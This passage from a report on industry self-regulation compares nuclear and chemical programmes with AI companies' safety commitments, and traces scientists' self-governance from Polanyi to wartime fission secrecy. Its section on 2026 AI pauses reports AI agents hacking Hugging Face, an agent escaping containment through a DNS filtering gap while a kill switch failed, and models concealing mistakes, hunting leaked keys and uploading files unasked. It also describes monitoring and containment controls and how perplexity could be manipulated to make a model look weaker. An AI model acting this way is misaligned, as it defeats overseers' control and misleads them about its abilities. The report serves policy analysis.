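where h<sub>0</sub>(t) is the usual pattern of risk as a period of operation goes on, a differs by plant and by era, and x covers such things as the time since the last refuelling. With the average hazard for 1976–79 set at 1, the hazard was 0.80 in 1980–85 and 0.51 in 1986–91. The worst plants improved most. Of the 15 with the highest initial hazards, 12 improved by a statistically significant amount, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest.

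Later figures also show improvement. An NRC fact sheet reports that plants used their safety systems about a tenth as often as 22 years earlier, and that workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about a sixth of its 1985 level. These comparisons start several years after the accident, so they cannot show whether the improvement began with it.

INPO's work coincided with stricter regulation by the NRC, which required better control rooms and more training, inspected plants more often and, from 1984, made utilities report every event that activated their safety systems. The NRC's closer monitoring led to years-long shutdowns at several plants in the late 1980s. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the Three Mile Island accident as a natural experiment that suddenly and permanently increased the intensity of NRC regulation.

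The evidence can distinguish the effects of these reforms from those of ordinary learning. Plants usually improve quickly when they are new and more slowly later, but those in the study improved faster as they entered their second decade, which fits reforms that took years to carry out. David and colleagues also doubt that chance explains the worst plants' improvement, since the best plants did not get worse.

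Separating INPO's effect from the NRC's is much harder. Both set out to reduce scrams, probably concentrated on the worst plants, and began their reforms soon after the accident. No group of American utilities stayed out of INPO to serve as a comparison. INPO's grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether plants improved after being marked down. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns. Any such estimate faces the same difficulty in separating INPO's effect from the NRC's.

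Regulators and industry divide the credit differently. The NRC, in its fact sheet, points to its own sharper rules. Ho Nieh, the NRC's current chair, told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and had made today's high levels of safety possible. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. The evidence suggests that private and public oversight both contributed, but it does not show that INPO would have succeeded alone.

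Even a large fall in outages is an imperfect sign of safety. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the site's other reactor had the lowest hazard of any plant in the sample, even though it had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident.

Utilities may be franker with INPO's inspectors because INPO keeps its findings secret, but citizens then learn less about the plants near them. GAO's *Nuclear regulation*, a 1991 report by Congress's auditors, found that the NRC had sometimes not issued a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry in private. In 1993 a group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader obtained what it said were confidential INPO findings, compared them with the NRC's, and accused the agency of having "abandoned tough regulation". An NRC spokesman replied that INPO's lists of problems were longer because its inspections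 went beyond safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

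Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required each company to have a programme for reducing pollution, but let it choose how much to cut. Companies assessed their own progress, and chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency.

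King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this lenient approach worked. They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the federal government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did by 1996.

A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity. The weight was 1 divided by the number of pounds a factory could spill before it had to report an emergency. Arsenic, with a limit of one pound, therefore counted 5,000 times as much as isopropyl alcohol, with a limit of 5,000 pounds. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. The gap between actual and predicted emissions measured how clean a facility was compared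 with similar ones. They averaged these gaps for each firm.

Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have changed non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing attention to them.

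King and Lenox's analysis gives little reason to think that the programme reduced pollution, but it is weaker evidence that joining made firms worse. When they compared each firm with itself over time, membership had no statistically significant effect, although that comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period and could miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier.

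Self-selection makes the programme's effect hard to measure, because firms that choose to join may differ from those that don't. A simple comparison would understate the effect if firms with stubborn pollution problems joined to get help, and overstate it if the firms that joined were going to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local officials in New Jersey pressed Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Dow would have more reason to join Responsible Care, which brings in all of a member's plants, but the pressure would not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

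With this correction, they still found no reduction in pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9% compared with similar plants. The average plant was cutting that pollution by 6% a year, so this increase would cancel more than a year's progress.

Self-regulation may have worked better for workplace safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved their accident record. One plausible reason is that an explosion hurts the company's own workers and equipment, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, as with the pathogen safeguards in the five-firm example.

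The programme's managers did tighten it. Its vice president, Yosie, answered King and Lenox's criticisms by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every American member also had to have an outside body certify its management system.

Certification seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. A certifier can confirm that a company has procedures for managing pollution without requiring the company to pollute less.

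Responsible Care may still have helped the companies. Barnett and King report in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after a major crisis in the industry, an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms than before, and that this harm fell once the industry had its self-regulatory programme. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' shared reputation by changing what people think of the industry instead of solving the underlying problem. Self-regulation based on reputation is therefore risky unless outsiders can check performance.

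### Conditions for success

The two programmes differed in most of the ways that could affect how well companies police one another.

| Condition | Nuclear power: INPO | Chemicals: Responsible Care in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | 26 utilities around 2010, including every operator | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms in the 1990s |
| Shared reputation | One accident could threaten every plant | The public blamed the whole industry, but could not easily tell whether members had improved |
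| Inspection | A two-week visit every two years | Self-assessment at first; outside certification from 2005 |
| Sanctions | Poor grades in front of other chief executives, higher premiums and a report to the regulator | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 |
| The state's role | The NRC could close a plant that INPO reported | Pollution laws applied, but no agency enforced the codes |

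Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but the studies of certification suggest that inspection achieves little if a bad result has no consequences. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", meaning people who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it. The NRC was such an outsider for INPO, and Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000 INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and one of those plants had to shut.

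Nuclear utilities also had a financial reason to follow INPO's advice, because much of it helped to pay for itself. David and colleagues estimated that fewer unplanned outages at the 27 plants with significant improvements saved $48 million a year in replacement power. Place told Camacho that restarting a plant after even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Utilities could also share good ideas without losing customers.

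### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI meets the first condition, since only a few companies make the most capable models. Whether it meets the second is less certain. A serious accident could hurt every developer, as Trout argues, but customers who lose faith in one can switch to another, so a company might also gain from a rival's failure. Households that bought nuclear electricity from a regional utility could seldom switch.

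Competition is another obstacle. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) lists several reasons why other industries find INPO hard to copy. The utilities faced a shared crisis and competed little because they served different regions. They also used nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. An inspection on INPO's model would let employees of one developer study another's unreleased system. An AI body could use permanent staff instead, but it would lose some of the current expertise that visiting engineers bring.

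Its inspections would also have to be more frequent. A reactor runs for decades, so inspectors who visit every two years see the same machine many times, but an AI model may stay at the frontier for only about a year. Inspectors would need to examine how a company trains, secures and monitors all its models, and return whenever those methods changed.

Real sanctions would be even harder to arrange. Trout favours a mutual insurer for the few largest developers, like the one nuclear utilities own, but thinks it is unlikely to form unless government requires insurance. Without such an insurer, a developer could leave the industry body and keep selling its models. Unlike reactor operators, American AI developers do not need a licence that a regulator could suspend. The June 2026 export-control order showed that the government can stop a model, but an AI version of INPO would need a permanent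 agency to which it could report a dangerous company.

An AI industry body would have little control over foreign rivals or freely downloadable models. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators founded a world association to share lessons, because accidents abroad damaged them too. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States. But an AI developer that adopted stricter rules might lose business to a foreign company, a risk American utilities did not face from Japanese plants. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run a copy. If someone then discovers a dangerous ability, neither the developer nor an industry body can recall every copy, whereas the NRC could shut down the Peach Bottom plant.

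Even INPO has so far attracted few new reactor companies. By April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, Camacho reports. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. In July TerraPower, an established developer of new designs, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). Meanwhile the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because Nieh considers the industry's safety culture strong. Utilities took four decades to build that culture, and most of the new companies have never built a reactor.

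## How AI companies have kept their own safety promises

AI companies have no common inspectorate like INPO, but they have made many public safety promises since 2023. Governments asked for some, and companies wrote others themselves. None carried a specific legal penalty, so what the companies did next is evidence of how well voluntary commitments work.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies gave the Biden White House eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

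- test models for dangerous abilities, using their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people identify AI-generated content
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to research risks to society became four questions, one of which was whether the company takes steps to protect children. They then searched what each of the 16 companies had published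 up to the end of 2024. On each indicator, a company scored 1 if they found enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst at protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies earned no points. That commitment has three indicators, which cover cybersecurity, detection of disloyal insiders, and limits on which staff can reach the weights.

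The main limit of the study is that it measures what companies disclose. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say how scores 0, though it may have good reason to keep those details from thieves. A company that publishes a convincing description scores 1 even if its staff ignore the procedure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. The 17% therefore shows that the public had very little evidence about whether companies protected their weights, not that most companies left them unprotected.

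Vague drafting made the promises harder to judge. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company with a weaker model could say the promises did not apply to that model. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. Some signatories promised to protect model weights although they mostly did not develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise, fit each company's business and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months. Such reports might also help show whether a promise changed a company's behaviour. The scores cannot show this, because a company such as OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing.

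### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Companies have also written detailed policies, usually called safety frameworks, which link a model's abilities to the precautions it needs. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then rules. For instance, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

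Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, although a board committee oversees their decisions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among their shared features.

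At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish such a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Shortly before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an update on how it had kept its summit promises, citing the framework it had first issued in December 2023.

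In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that followed Anthropic's example and published frameworks. But at least one company that signed in Seoul, the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), missed the Paris summit deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Z.ai still had no published framework 16 months after the summit. The index also urged Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full framework, and neither company faced a penalty.

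Some of the safety frameworks that companies adopted changed what the companies did. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of its policy, it credited the original with pushing it to build classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later made some of the same practices compulsory. OpenAI now keeps one document for its legal duties and another for its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond the law, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

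A company that writes its own safety rules can also relax them. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy's version history to several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it switched on stricter safeguards, it also narrowed the security standard that came with them. Anthropic called the change minor. The old standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats the company had to defend against, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders.

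### Why companies dropped their promises to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. It split the old requirements into a modest list that Anthropic would meet whatever its rivals did and a more demanding list that it recommended for the whole industry. Protecting model weights from theft by a hostile state became one of the recommendations.

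Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company could not meet the most demanding security standards alone, since stopping the best-equipped spy agencies would probably take help from the national security community.

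Competition also influenced the decision. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but they show that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. The first version limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened it in the second.

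The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that its models had not reached a danger threshold, because reaching one would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one. The timing does not prove that Anthropic raised the threshold to avoid reaching it, and the company did publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. But outsiders had no independent test result to compare with Anthropic's judgement.

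In exchange for the pledge it dropped, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and began publishing safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished one of these goals, an automated method for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, almost three months early. In April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside review of its risk reports.

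Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to think that honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it will not keep. They still worried that rivals would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. By June, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. One would expect companies in a prisoner's dilemma to behave this way, although the institute's index does not show that any of the others copied Anthropic.

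Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the same index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the results, the best grade was a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for keeping control of far more capable systems.

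These grades depend heavily on the reviewers' views. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights, because businesses that use these models can add their own safety controls. The findings about missing frameworks and rewritten pledges are more reliable than the grades, since anyone can check them against the companies' own documents.

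### The pauses of 2026

Soon after the index appeared, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release and held back its largest planned training run. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for caution: OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and early evidence suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also moved resources to safety work.

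In September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October after another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

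In November OpenAI published its new controls in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. They vary with the stage a model has reached:

- During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access and relies mainly on containment and monitoring. A central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.
- When employees start to use a model in their work, it may reach the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's own training to behave well, on classifiers and on monitoring.
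- Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and has outsiders examine the most capable models. After release, it also looks for users who misuse them.

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. These controls address real failures, since a 35-second stop would have ended the September escape much sooner. But the account of how well they work comes from OpenAI. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, "aspirational".

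On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. The pause applied to the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can continue training and use a model internally while holding back its release.

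These decisions count against the claim that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 14 and 11 days, and neither depended on a rival doing the same. Anthropic delayed a release nine months after it had dropped its promise to pause, so a company's written policy is not always a good guide to its behaviour. Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), although one day's share price cannot show that caution benefits a company in the long run.

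However, all these pauses were short, and the companies themselves decided when to end them. OpenAI also acted after its models had escaped, whereas safety frameworks are meant to prevent harm. No company has yet publicly passed the harder test of withholding a model for a year because it could not make it safe, while rivals kept releasing theirs.

### What companies disclosed, and when

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Among other things, its models had concealed mistakes, searched for leaked access keys, and uploaded files to public websites without asking. The earliest had happened the previous October, about 11 months before the public learned of it.

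Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any OpenAI employee can now propose an incident for publication. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, but complex cases will take longer. One of its researchers said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common standard for disclosure.

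OpenAI said the incidents happened because its security controls had been too weak to catch them and its models had improved faster than it expected. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many such incidents. Other developers have had similar failures. Besides Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access, Meta has disclosed a testing incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

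The disclosures are evidence of some goodwill, because the companies published embarrassing facts that outsiders would have struggled to discover. But the public may learn of a problem long after it happens, and the company chooses how to describe it. Other facts came out only through the press. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, better monitoring software would not have been enough, because the executives already had warnings and did not act on them.

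A count of disclosed incidents is also a poor measure of safety. A company that reports ten incidents may be less safe than one that reports two, or it may look harder and publish more. Outsiders cannot tell which without access to both companies' logs. Rewarding companies for reporting fewer incidents could discourage them from looking.

### Agreed limits on capability

If companies drop their promises because they fear falling behind, one remedy would be for all of them to agree on the same limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits could rise over time, but companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would also need to agree on how to measure ability, and perplexity is one candidate.

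Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>),

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position i. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) If the model always gives the right word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on ability would be a floor that a model's perplexity must not fall below. The measure is cheap to calculate and does not depend on a list of exam questions that models may have already seen.

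But a developer could easily manipulate its model's perplexity. Suppose a model gives the right word a probability of 0.8 each time, for a perplexity of 1.25. Its developer could flatten the probabilities so that the right word gets only 0.4 but is still the model's first choice. The perplexity would double to 2.5, and the model would appear much weaker while choosing the same words.

A limit on perplexity could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

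Even with a better measure, the agreement would have to comply with antitrust law, since it would restrict what competitors may build. Each company would also need to know that the others were reporting honestly about models no outsider had seen, so the companies would probably need a common inspector.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026 does provide for outside auditors. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among them. Mascellino explains its four steps, which the accord calls layers:

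- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

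The accord creates no new legal duties and no penalties for companies that ignore it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced innovation with regulation. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. Amodei, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start".

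At first the accord had no deadlines. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, after the task force met the six companies, the White House announced deadlines, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Part of the accord | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
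|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal team | Form the team | No new deadline |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | No new deadline |
| Board committee | No deadline | Aim to meet and review compliance |

These promises are easier to check than those of 2023, because in January anyone will be able to ask whether each company has named an auditor. But the companies have agreed only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, with no requirement to show them to the public or a regulator. As with certification in the chemical industry, an auditor could confirm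 that a company has a procedure without finding out whether its models are safe.

Companies can let outsiders look more closely, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. It investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. This outside scrutiny was possible only because OpenAI cooperated, and it came only after the damage. Anthropic's rewritten policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has removed a significant amount from the published version. Williams and Freund say that in other cases Anthropic is "grading its own homework".

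Outsiders still cannot tell how well companies protect their model weights, how many incidents they have found but not published, how close their unreleased models are to a danger threshold, or how often executives overrule their safety staff. An auditor could answer these questions with access to the models, the incident logs and the records of decisions. Under the accord, companies hire the auditors and can decide how much of this to show them.

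## Governance by the research community, from atomic physics to gene editing

Scientists already govern much of their own work without auditors or inspectors. They review one another's papers, choose whom to hire and decide whose results to trust. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gave the classic defence of this arrangement, arguing that only scientists can direct research well. Since 1939, researchers have tried several times to extend this authority to judging whether work is too dangerous.

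### Polanyi's argument

Polanyi compares scientists to a group of people who must finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, they will get almost nowhere, because few of any one person's pieces fit together. They do best working in sight of one another, so that whenever someone places a piece, the others can look for what now fits. Scientists coordinate this way by reading each other's published results. A central director would reduce the group's ability to that of one person.

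No scientist understands more than a small part of science, but Polanyi argued that specialists can still share standards because each can judge work in neighbouring fields. These neighbourhoods overlap, forming chains that run from astronomy to medicine. Scientists therefore hold authority over one another, with nobody above them. They use it to decide who gets university posts, which papers are published and where grants go.

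Polanyi also thought the public could not steer research towards useful ends. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science," he wrote, "you cannot shape it." His reason was that nobody can predict what a discovery will lead to. On a BBC programme in January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could name a technical use for the theory of relativity.

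This was a defence of scientists' freedom to choose their own problems, not a plan for policing hazards. Applying it to AI governance also requires assuming that the people best able to judge the quality of research are best able to judge its dangers, and that they will hold back when they should. That is a much stronger claim, and whether it holds depends on the community's norms, size and independence from financial interests.

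The norms that Polanyi described reward plausible, valuable and original work, but not restraint. Scientists gain by publishing first, and the jigsaw method works only if everyone shows their pieces, so a scientist who keeps a dangerous result secret goes against both ambition and custom.

A moratorium is harder to maintain in a large field because a single group can break it. If each of five laboratories has an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all five do is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%. For 150 laboratories it is 0.95<sup>150</sup>, or about one in 2,200. Real laboratories influence one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why peer pressure suits small fields. Ordinary scientific standards survive in large fields because one bad paper does little damage.

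Polanyi deliberately left the large amount of research in industrial and government laboratories out of his account. He thought the source of a grant did not matter as long as scientific opinion decided who received it. Where scientific opinion was weak, he warned, politics and business would "play havoc with appointments". Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes the warnings about economic influence seriously but thinks Polanyi's main conclusions need moderating.

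### How physicists kept fission secret

The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from the Nazis, began to worry about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, more than five years before scientists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, used letters and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Leading British physicists thought the reaction was unworkable and secrecy was alien to science. Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" when Szilard made the same case to him at Columbia University in early 1939, after news of uranium fission had reached New York.

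By March, both the Columbia group and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had found that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons might split other nuclei in turn. If each fission releases n neutrons and a fraction f of them cause another fission, the reaction sustains itself only if

n × f ≥ 1.

The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, so at least half of the neutrons would have to cause another fission to sustain a chain reaction, which seemed barely possible. More neutrons per fission would make a chain reaction much more likely, and Szilard wanted to keep the number secret.

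On 15 March German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold back the Columbia papers. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality but agreed to go along with the majority. Joliot's team had meanwhile published its finding that fission releases neutrons, though not how many. Within weeks, Szilard's friends had won over prominent British physicists, a group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, so only the French still had to agree.

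The French team refused. Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, blamed one letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement that, as far as the French knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If rivals published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken American news release had also convinced the French that the important facts were already leaking out.

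On 22 April the French team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5. At 3.5, fewer than a third of the neutrons would need to cause another fission to sustain a chain reaction. Physicists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries.

Secrecy succeeded in the United States a year later. The government still left the matter to the scientists. In April 1940 an admiral suggested that they censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, joined a publications committee of the National Research Council and wrote to journal editors. Under his plan, editors would send papers on fission to the committee, which would circulate the sensitive ones to a few researchers and hold them back from print. When those papers came out, they would carry their original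 dates, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Within a few weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission.

The committee succeeded partly because a few editors controlled what was published, most of the physicists wanted the same side to win, and physicists had become much more afraid. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who would have opposed the plan six months earlier, told Breit that the United States was "essentially on a war basis".

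One paper they withheld showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from AI, is more cautious in *New report* (2015). It says Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

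### Asilomar and the moratorium on recombinant DNA

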